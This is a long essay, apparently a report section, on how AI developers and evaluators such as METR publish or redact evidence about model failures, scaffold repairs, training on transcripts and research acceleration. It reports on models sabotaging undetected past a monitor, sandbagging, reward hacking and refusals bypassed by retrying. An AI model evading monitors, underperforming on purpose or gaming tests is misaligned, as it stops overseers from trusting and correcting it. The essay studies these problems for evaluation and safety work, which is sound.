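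Anthropic seems to have responded by revising the report. METR published an updated review alongside the original, covering changes it expected in the public version. It promised a further review if the final changes materially affected its opinion.

Anthropic didn't always need a new account of a model's failures to argue that the model was safe. In July, it supported its case for Claude Opus 5 by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already judged very low. This kind of argument saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new model.

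Anthropic issued another risk report in August, and the private version contains more evidence than the public one. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimated Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

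This is compatible with Anthropic's September judgment that Mythos 5.1 was well below the company's own researchers, because an agent can take over many tasks without being able to do a researcher's whole job. It also illustrates the gap METR pointed out in May. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

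Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the statement on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic can therefore say it has reached the threshold while maintaining that its current models fall short of its researchers.

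### What happens when a developer stops claiming inability

Once a developer says that a model has reached a threshold, the model's failures no longer support the case for safety at that level, and the developer has to rely on safeguards instead. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include a system that monitors all of the model's internal work with tools and alerts staff who can stop it.

But safeguards depend on inability too, since a monitor is useful only if the model can't get past it. OpenAI tests this by asking the model to carry out sabotage without being detected, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes succeeds. OpenAI hasn't found evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the danger may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This is a claim about what the model can't do, so the causes of failure matter here too. If a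 monitor catches an agent, that would be a good reason to trust the monitor if the agent couldn't conceal a complicated plan, but not if it misunderstood the instruction to hide.

Developers also need evidence that a model falls short of the next capability level. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra at High for self-improvement, so readers will want to know how far it is from Critical. The GPT-6.2 card's table of contents has separate headings for tests of Critical biological and hacking abilities. For self-improvement, it lists tests of the High level and "additional informational assessments".

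Anthropic's statement raises a different difficulty, because transcripts of current models can't directly confirm or refute a prediction about future ones. Declaring a threshold early is still the more cautious choice. If Anthropic is wrong, it will have adopted some precautions too soon, whereas wrongly claiming that a model lacks a capability could leave a dangerous model without them. But a developer that declares a threshold early no longer has to explain where its models fall short, so outsiders may find it harder to see how quickly the remaining weaknesses are disappearing.

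OpenAI has continued to publish some of this information since giving up its claim. It has renewed a proposal that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development, and said in September that the law should require them to track this publicly. Readers can use OpenAI's task-completion figures to track how often agents fail, but not to tell whether the same few weaknesses cause most of the remaining failures.

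## Does publishing the cause of a failure help others to fix it?

If the evaluators in the invented run published its whole transcript, with a note that the scaffold had stopped a good script after sixty seconds, this could do harm in four ways. A rival developer could raise the same limit in its own scaffold. A developer could train a model on the transcript, which contains most of a working attack. The transcript could accidentally end up in a future model's training data and spoil the test. And a criminal could learn that the model writes good exploits and only needs more time to run them.

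Each harm from publishing details of a failure needs separate evidence, because a detail that causes one harm may not contribute to another. A one-line note on the cause of a failure is enough to help a rival developer, but nobody could train a model on it. Developers take at least some of these harms seriously, since Anthropic cited the risk of accelerating its competitors when it redacted METR's report.

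*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for caution in publishing. It argues that results alone can be hazardous, because proof that an attack is possible may attract investment in it. It compares this to the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s was reportedly that it could be built. Test datasets are hazardous because others can fine-tune models on them. Elicitation techniques may help a bad actor get the same abilities out of a similar model, so the paper advises evaluators to be especially careful with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find.

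Shevlane and colleagues also worry that developers who learn they are falling behind may cut back on safety to catch up. They suggest that developers could tell each other when a model passes a high threshold and wait until the model's release to share more.

Most of these warnings concern successes. A failed test doesn't prove that an attack is possible, so an explanation of a failure most resembles an elicitation technique. Shevlane and colleagues gave reasons for their concerns but no measurements. Since then, researchers have run many relevant experiments while trying to build better agents.

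### Copying the repair

Some repairs change only the test. When Transluce installed software packages that transcripts had shown were missing from a hacking test, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. A label naming the missing packages would have been enough to make this repair. A real attacker would already have installed them, so publishing the label helps other evaluators get accurate scores but is of almost no use to developers.

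Repairs to the agent's own scaffold are more worrying, and agents can now make them without human help. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models improve their own scaffolds. Each model started with a very basic scaffold and attempted a set of tasks. The system then grouped the failed runs by the grader's reason for rejecting them, how the agent's behaviour had contributed, and the general habit behind that behaviour. The model read descriptions of these failures and proposed small changes. The system kept a change only if it raised the score on one of two groups of tasks without lowering it on the other.

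Scores rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. GLM-5 made the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 42.2% to 53.9%.

The models that proposed these changes received structured descriptions of failures, not the raw transcripts. Zhang and colleagues say that a label such as "timeout" would be too coarse, because two runs that time out can need different fixes. But the right fix, once found, often fits in a sentence. One change was an instruction for Qwen3.5 not to repeat a failed command unchanged, and another was an instruction for MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file early. A published explanation that detailed would reveal most of the fix.

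A rival might still gain little from it, because those two instructions are fairly obvious and the three models needed different ones. The starting scaffolds were also deliberately minimal, so a developer that has spent a year on its scaffold has probably already fixed many of these problems.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much detail an automated repairer needs. A coding agent, Claude Code, rewrote the scaffold around another model that was sorting texts into categories. In every version, the coding agent could see the code and scores of earlier scaffolds. With only these, its scaffolds had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding AI-written summaries of what had happened raised this only to 34.9%, but access to the full transcripts raised it to 50.0%.

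This suggests that evaluators could publish summaries with little downside but should be more careful with transcripts. However, the evidence is one experiment on text classification, and a good human diagnosis might help much more than those AI summaries. *EMHO* (2026) reports a similar comparison with an agent that performs navigation tasks, where transcripts mattered less. The agent scored 63.3% when the repairer saw only the score, 66.7% when it also saw transcripts, 70.0% when it saw the history of earlier repairs instead, and 76.7% when it saw both. These scores would fit a set of 30 tasks, in which case the highest and lowest differ by only four tasks.

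Some repairs also work for other models. Lee and colleagues had the coding agent write a program that finds useful worked examples for hard mathematics problems. They chose the best version using one small model, then gave it to four others. Accuracy across the five models rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points. A rival would probably benefit from copying this program, but might gain nothing from an instruction written to correct GLM-5's particular habits.

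Whether a label is enough to fix a failure depends a lot on the failure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) studied agents that train other models. This work is close to the automated AI research that developers make safety claims about. The researchers added guidance on common mistakes and compared 100 runs from before and after. The share of runs good enough to keep rose from 42% to 56%, barely more than chance could easily explain. Runs that used too little training data fell from 22 to 3, but runs that relied mainly on artificial data fell only from 22 to 18.

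A published cause is more useful to other developers when it is specific. The label "used too little training data" makes the fix fairly clear, but developers can't tell what to change from "bad reasoning", the most common label in METR's GPT-4o report. Labels can also be wrong, and *Sentry* (2026) argues that a lesson drawn from a failed repair will fail on later tasks too. Other developers would therefore have to test a published explanation before relying on it.

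Better scaffolds also have limits. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Elicitation or Expansion?* whether improved scaffolds let a model solve new tasks or just solve more often the ones it could already solve. On a test of predicting criminal charges, a new scaffold raised a small model's success rate on a single attempt by 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from tasks the model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts with the old scaffold. On the hardest questions in a test of looking up and combining facts, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts barely changed.

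One example should worry anyone relying on an argument that a model is incapable of a task. The model had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold made it search twice for much the same thing, and it failed all 128 times. A new scaffold searched for the name it had just found, and the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. A badly written search step had caused the original failures, though a score of 0 out of 128 looks like very strong evidence of inability. Publishing that cause would have refuted the claim of inability and shown everyone how to fix the failure.

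Transcripts have also become easier to exploit. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents became good enough to carry it out. In their most demanding experiment, the agent read a median of 82 files before each proposal. In 2023, a rival would have needed people to read an evaluator's transcripts, but now it can give them to an agent.

### Training on the transcripts

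A developer can also skip the diagnosis and train a model to imitate the transcripts. Developers have usually used only successful runs for this. *ClawTrack* (2026), for example, collected runs by strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but kept only those with a correct answer and good reasoning. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, warns that this filtering can remove the data that teaches an agent to recover from mistakes.

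*Terminal-World* (2026) tested the value of failed runs. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, attempt 5,723 computer tasks. They trained smaller models on the transcripts and measured how often these models solved tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Transcripts used for training | Number | Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | Larger model (14 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
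| Successful and failed runs | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| A smaller set of both | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Successful runs only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Both, but training the model away from failed runs | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

Adding the failed runs clearly helped, though part of the gain came from having more data. Comparing the two sets of 2,300 is fairer. The mixed set did better, but only by two of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks for each model. The last row supports the researchers' explanation that failed runs contain many correct steps, since training against whole runs also discourages those steps.

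*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) turns failed runs into training examples by rewriting the instruction to match what the agent achieved. For example, if an agent searches seven suppliers for a part under a certain price and finds only one slightly above it, it has failed the task but compared the suppliers correctly. With a new instruction, the run becomes a successful example of a different task. Ding used failed runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to train four other models, including GPT-4o. All four did better than when trained on successful runs alone, by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Processing 3,000 failed runs cost $2.98.

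Ding also tried leaving the failed runs unchanged except for a note in front of each that the attempt had failed. The note improved results by less than one point, so the value came from the transcript and the rewritten instruction.

Failed runs may be more useful when a stronger model produced them. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on useful actions from a stronger model's failed runs, and the agents then solved some problems they couldn't solve before. The runs that evaluators would publish are often of this kind, because evaluators test the best available models on very hard tasks. Such runs would be of little use for other training methods. *Trial and Error* (2024) pairs an agent's own failures with an expert's successes, so another company's failures wouldn't be the right data. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) trains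 agents to prefer runs with fewer failed actions, because errors stay in an agent's context and may affect its later decisions.

Nearly all of these methods need transcripts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a training pipeline whose AI reviewer is instructed not to rely on excerpts or summaries when deciding whether a run is worth using. Publishing labels therefore carries almost no risk of this harm, and publishing short excerpts carries little, though a long excerpt might contain useful actions like those Lan and colleagues extracted.

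A single evaluation, such as METR's thousand or so runs per model, might produce enough transcripts to improve a model through training. *Terminal-World* trained its smaller model on just a thousand transcripts, and it solved 9% to 10% of the tasks, compared with 2.2% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training. METR's transcripts would probably help less, because METR repeats the same tasks several times, while *Terminal-World* chose its tasks to cover a wide range of skills.

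The transcripts in *Terminal-World* cost only about seven cents each to produce. Developers can easily make their own ordinary transcripts, so publishing more of them makes little difference. But publishing a closed model's raw reasoning would give other developers something they can't simply buy, because the model's developer usually hides it from customers.

### Leaks into training data

Contamination can happen without anyone deliberately misusing a transcript. Even a failed run can contain most of the answer, as the sixty-second example does.

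A model that has seen the solutions will probably score too high. When a test is used to argue that a model can't do something dangerous, this is the safer kind of mistake, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Making a model look safer than it is would be worse, and Shevlane and colleagues describe how a developer could do this by deliberately training a model to look safe on known tests, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A developer could train its model to fail a published set of hacking tasks and then cite the failures as evidence that the model can't hack. It would need only the tasks to do this, so withholding explanations of earlier failures wouldn't prevent it.

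Evaluators can usually explain why an agent failed without revealing the test. For example, they can write that "the agent assumed the server had been fixed after a timeout" without identifying the server or describing how to break into it. The risk of contamination is therefore a good reason to withhold transcripts of private tasks, but a poor reason to withhold the causes of failure.

Published transcripts might also teach models bad behaviour. A forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, discusses Anthropic's finding that training models on descriptions of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) made them do it more often. Transcripts of agents cheating or deliberately underperforming might have a similar effect. That would be a serious problem for evaluators, because these transcripts are among those safety researchers most want to read. Encrypting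 them, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does, would reduce this risk.

Researchers could look for contamination in benchmarks that already release transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues mention that the leaderboards for SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench now release them. But scores have been rising on nearly every benchmark, so a rise after transcripts are released wouldn't show that the transcripts caused it. No one seems to have measured how much published transcripts of failed runs have inflated later scores.

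### Help for malicious users

The AI Security Institute points out that a pass rate doesn't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or how much each extra bit of work would help. Evaluators need this information to judge a claim that a model can't do something, and a criminal deciding whether to use the model would want it too.

A label for the cause of a failure may be enough to help an attacker. If a report says that an agent usually finds the vulnerability but fails at the last step, a skilled attacker knows which step to do by hand. Withholding the transcripts would do little to prevent this. In METR's experiment with GPT-4o, four of ten failed runs succeeded after staff corrected one type of mistake, which gives some idea of how useful well-aimed help can be. However, those staff were experts who could see the whole run, and the tasks weren't attacks.

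The danger of publishing the cause of a failure depends on whether an attacker could easily have found it alone. The AI Security Institute disclosed that it got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by retrying a few times, but anyone who was refused would probably try that anyway. An attacker using an agent to break into a network can also watch where it gets stuck. Someone trying to make a biological weapon gets much slower feedback, and may not know which of thirty laboratory steps went wrong. An evaluator's explanation of why a model's laboratory instructions failed could save that person months. This fits the advice from Shevlane and colleagues to guard techniques that took expertise or long experimentation to find.

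It also matters whether the model is open-weight. If a report reveals a weakness in a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix it or block the users exploiting it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. This is a plausible reason for more caution with open-weight models, but no experiment has compared how far malicious users get with and without an explanation of a model's failures.

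### The case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper with Shevlane and others, argued in 2023 that sharing information about what agents can and can't do would substantially reduce the risks from AI. He then led the organisation whose evaluations team later became METR. He applied his argument to detailed accounts of agents' weaknesses, and even to small improvements in their design, where evaluators couldn't easily separate these from the results.

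Christiano argued, in part, that better agents might not be a bad thing. Agents at the time worked through steps that people could read and check, which seemed safer than training one large system to do everything internally. Christiano also thought that developers were neglecting agents. If so, the easy improvements would come eventually, and making them early would leave fewer to arrive suddenly later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later. A day of preparation would be worth about twice as much when AI was more powerful, so the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out.

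This part of the case is weaker now. Developers no longer neglect agents, so there is less of a backlog for early sharing to clear. Critics also predicted that developers would train agents end to end on complicated tasks instead of assembling them from readable steps, and reinforcement learning has since become a large part of agent development.

Christiano's other arguments don't depend on how agents work. One is that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions, and another is that governments respond to clear evidence of what it can do. In Christiano's view, published information also mostly benefits people who aren't building the models, because those who are already have a good sense of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times larger than the harm from faster progress, but called this a wild guess. The claim about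 who benefits is the most useful because it can be checked against evidence.

Cotra argued in September 2026 that publishing evidence about the risk of losing control of AI has three benefits. One is that AI companies can learn from each other. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately, so they mostly rely on public documents. Cotra often talks to researchers at these companies who read rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn about practical matters such as monitoring, and says the documents rarely contain enough detail to help much.

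Publishing also lets scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from moving fast, so Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Finally, readers can judge the evaluators, as Cotra's comments on the Hugging Face investigation illustrate.

The benefit to companies also somewhat supports the case for caution. If their researchers study rivals' documents for safety methods, they'll also notice other useful fixes. A company could use an account of how a rival's monitor missed a dangerous action to improve its own monitor, and an account of why an agent gave up early to improve its own agent. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property.

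### Who would gain from disclosure?

The main reply to the fear that publication will accelerate AI development is that leading developers already have far more transcripts than any evaluator could publish. This is convincing for a developer studying its own model. The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment repaired their scaffolds using only their own runs. Producing 6,390 transcripts, the number of hacking runs in the AI Security Institute's data, would cost about $470 at *Terminal-World*'s price. Hacking runs are much longer, but even at a hundred times the price they would cost about $47,000, which is very little for a leading developer.

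The reply is weaker when an evaluator has tested something the developer hasn't. A private cyber range may expose weaknesses that the developer's own tests don't, and a careful diagnosis saves the developer's staff some work. Developers also don't have transcripts of their rivals' unreleased models. The reply doesn't address contamination or malicious users.

Developers that are further behind have fewer staff and less computing power, so a published diagnosis might help them more. But they can already get plenty of help from published research. Lee and colleagues released their scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Kim and colleagues released their code and transcripts. A paragraph in an evaluation report about an agent that gives up too early adds little to this.

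Open-weight developers could gain more from full transcripts of the best closed models than from labels and short explanations, especially if the transcripts include the raw reasoning. Any improvement would then reach everyone who downloads their models, including people who remove the safeguards.

Safety researchers outside the companies would gain the most from published causes of failure, relative to what they have now. They can run public models, but they usually can't test the strongest ones with safeguards off or see the transcripts from private evaluations. Unlike a score, a count of failures by cause would let them check a claim that a model can't do a task. The model's developer would learn little from the count that it couldn't find in its own records.

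Nobody has measured how much any of these groups would gain. The repair experiments used transcripts the researchers had generated themselves, and the training experiments used runs they had collected for that purpose. None gave a developer an evaluator's published account of a failure and checked whether the developer's agent improved as a result.

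## How is evidence redacted, and what can a reader still judge?

Developers consider the risk of helping rivals when they decide what an outside evaluator may publish. An evaluator who wants to see private evidence usually has to accept the developer's terms first. Those terms may let the developer veto publication of a review or redact passages from it. The right to redact may cover the whole text or only passages that draw on non-public information. The evaluator may also have the right to tell readers, in a redaction statement, that the developer removed material and whether the findings depend on it.

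Suppose the developer in the invented test of 60 hacking attempts lets an evaluator read every transcript, and the evaluator finds that 18 of the 54 failures came from faulty exercises. A developer with a veto could block the review, leaving the public with only the 10% score. If it had only a right to redact, it could still delete the count of 18, and readers might take the rest of the review as an endorsement. If the evaluator can say that its main doubt about the score rests on a deleted count, readers will know not to rely on the 10%, even without seeing the number.

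### METR's terms in 2025 and early 2026

OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later said that METR had removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Readers would probably miss the reasoning extracts most, because they are the closest of these to a transcript of a failed run, and a shortened excerpt can leave out the cause of a failure.

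That October, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on redactions in one of Anthropic's own documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Part of the argument was an inability claim: Opus 4 was unreliable on complicated tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR read the report with and without the deletions and applied four tests to them:

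- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the deletions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any deletion mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the deletions fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each deletion where it occurred, and METR confirmed this publicly to give readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact. METR also accepted Anthropic's reasons, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets.

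The only material deletions concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information. The final public version disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Readers could therefore see what kind of evidence supported the inability claim, but not the estimate itself.

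Some evidence was missing for reasons other than redaction. Anthropic argued that its "very significant efforts" to make Opus 4 perform reliably would have made sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) difficult. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't described this training well enough to support the claim. If the training concentrated on short tasks, for example, a model might still be able to sandbag on long ones.

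Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. In its March 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Redaction matters less when a conclusion rests partly on public experience, because outsiders can check that part themselves.

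A developer can also withhold evidence by never putting it in the document, and a statement that covers only deleted passages would miss that evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's separate argument about automated research in May, there were no specific deletions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But the argument relied heavily on private material, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey that METR criticised. METR had seen some of this through other projects, but it didn't review whether Anthropic should have left the material out.

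METR got more editorial freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR states in its redaction statement that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

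METR said it had mentioned a redaction in that statement only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it called subjective. It also said the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. Some of these might have illustrated the weaknesses in strategic judgment, for which the public summary gives little evidence, but readers can't tell. METR challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant.

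Before approving the use of its private information, any company could also leave the project without an announcement. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether a fifth withdrew after seeing METR's findings. An evaluator can disclose such a withdrawal in a redaction statement only if it has the right to name companies that leave.

### More access, more redaction

METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. In its November reports, METR cites this statement as the basis for its right to say whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because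 some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement, and it discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but didn't change any conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

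| METR's work | Developer's control over publication | What METR disclosed about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the report | They didn't affect the conclusions or tone |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, on February and March 2026 | Each company could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently | Nothing else important to the conclusions was missing, except where noted |
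| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the November assessment, but it removed much more from the assessment, probably because the November team had seen far more confidential data. Jurkovic and colleagues had based the October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom. Readers may also be unable to tell how a veto affected what was published, because they see only the reviews that the developer allowed.

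### How METR measured acceleration at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the November assessment. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

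Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

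METR's main measure of progress was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For unreleased models, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as public models. It then compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. This produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

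The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty about each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

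Anthropic allowed METR to publish the part of the private evidence that covers unreleased models, and this changed what a careful reader should conclude. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make that hard to argue. They also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

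Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear goals and gradable results). They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not carry over fully to open-ended research.

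METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, though it was very uncertain. Applying that share to the estimate of 1.9 implies that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without the extra help from AI. Anthropic staff did not agree on AI's share. Brinsa describes one researcher who was trying far more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement, and another who thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the training run.

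### What Anthropic removed, and why

Readers can examine much of the benchmark calculation, but less of the evidence behind METR's wider judgments. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR says that the table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

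The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which are steps in the research that could stop progress from accelerating further. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would do this. Readers need to know how hard the evaluators looked, just as they do when a report claims that an agent can't do something. The public conclusion would read much the same whether the evaluators examined every stage of training and found no obstacle or lacked good data on some stages.

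METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions matter more, because other experts could reasonably have reached different conclusions from the same evidence. According to Brinsa, METR complained that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

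Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and reported reaching many of the same conclusions. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. This concern is plausible, since a rival could use figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power, or on which parts of research AI speeds up most, to decide where to invest.

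Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see more. METR published a conclusion it might never have reached without the private evidence. If every evaluator had to publish everything it saw, developers would probably show them less. But Anthropic's defence doesn't apply equally to every detail. A precise breakdown of training compute could save a rival some expensive experiments, while a statement that METR found no bottleneck at a particular stage might reveal much less.

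This evidence was about the pace of AI research, not failed tests, but it is relevant to what evaluators can publish about failures. An account of what slows research down would probably include work that agents still do badly. Publishing that information would help readers judge whether AI could soon automate research, but it could also help developers decide what to improve next.

### Two versions of one risk report

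Anthropic wrote a private and a public version of its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, it reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

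METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess. If the true figure was more likely below the central estimate than above it, it was probably below two. But readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain Anthropic was. Someone reading "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3. Similarly, reporting only that an agent scored under the 25% mark in the invented test would be accurate for both 10% and 24%. A small improvement in the scaffold could take an agent from 24% to 25%, so readers need the number to judge the safety margin.

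METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The private version therefore didn't change the main safety conclusion, but it gave more reason to think Anthropic was close to having to take further action.

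The commercial reason for redaction seems weak here. Rivals can't learn how to achieve a nearly twofold overall speed-up just from knowing its size, though they might from details of the training process. Knowing the number could still lead them to put more money into automating research, much as Shevlane and colleagues feared that proof of a dangerous ability would attract investment. But the public already knew that AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, so the more precise estimate probably added little to that risk.

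METR's correction came on 5 November, two to three months after Anthropic's report. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, so in that time Anthropic would have made about as much progress as it previously made in four to six months. An outside review can correct misleading public wording, but when models are improving quickly, the developer may have moved on to newer models by the time the correction arrives.

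### What a redaction statement can't replace

In the invented test, readers would learn almost nothing from the statement "some information has been removed." A better statement would include what the developer removed (the number of faulty exercises), why (to protect its private tests), and which result depends on it (the evaluator's estimate of the agent's ability). It would also include whether the developer could have blocked the review and whether the evaluator relied on private evidence that never appeared in the draft. Readers could then decide which conclusions to trust less.

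Even a statement this clear depends on the evaluator's opinion of what matters. In October 2025, METR considered whether the deletions were material to its own disagreements with Anthropic. Another expert might have had a different objection, and a deletion that METR considered unimportant might have been crucial to it. METR can help by describing what kind of information is missing, but that expert would still need the evidence to test the objection.

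A redaction statement also can't reveal a mistake that the evaluator hasn't noticed. If an evaluator's AI judge mislabelled many failures, the evaluator's count of spurious failures would be wrong, but the evaluator could still truthfully say that the developer's redactions hadn't affected the count.

Cotra argues that evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify cleanly. A financial auditor can vouch for private accounts partly because accountants agree on how to check them. AI evaluators agree much less on how to check developers' claims, so when a developer removes the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator's methods as well as its honesty.

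## What do governments see that the public does not?

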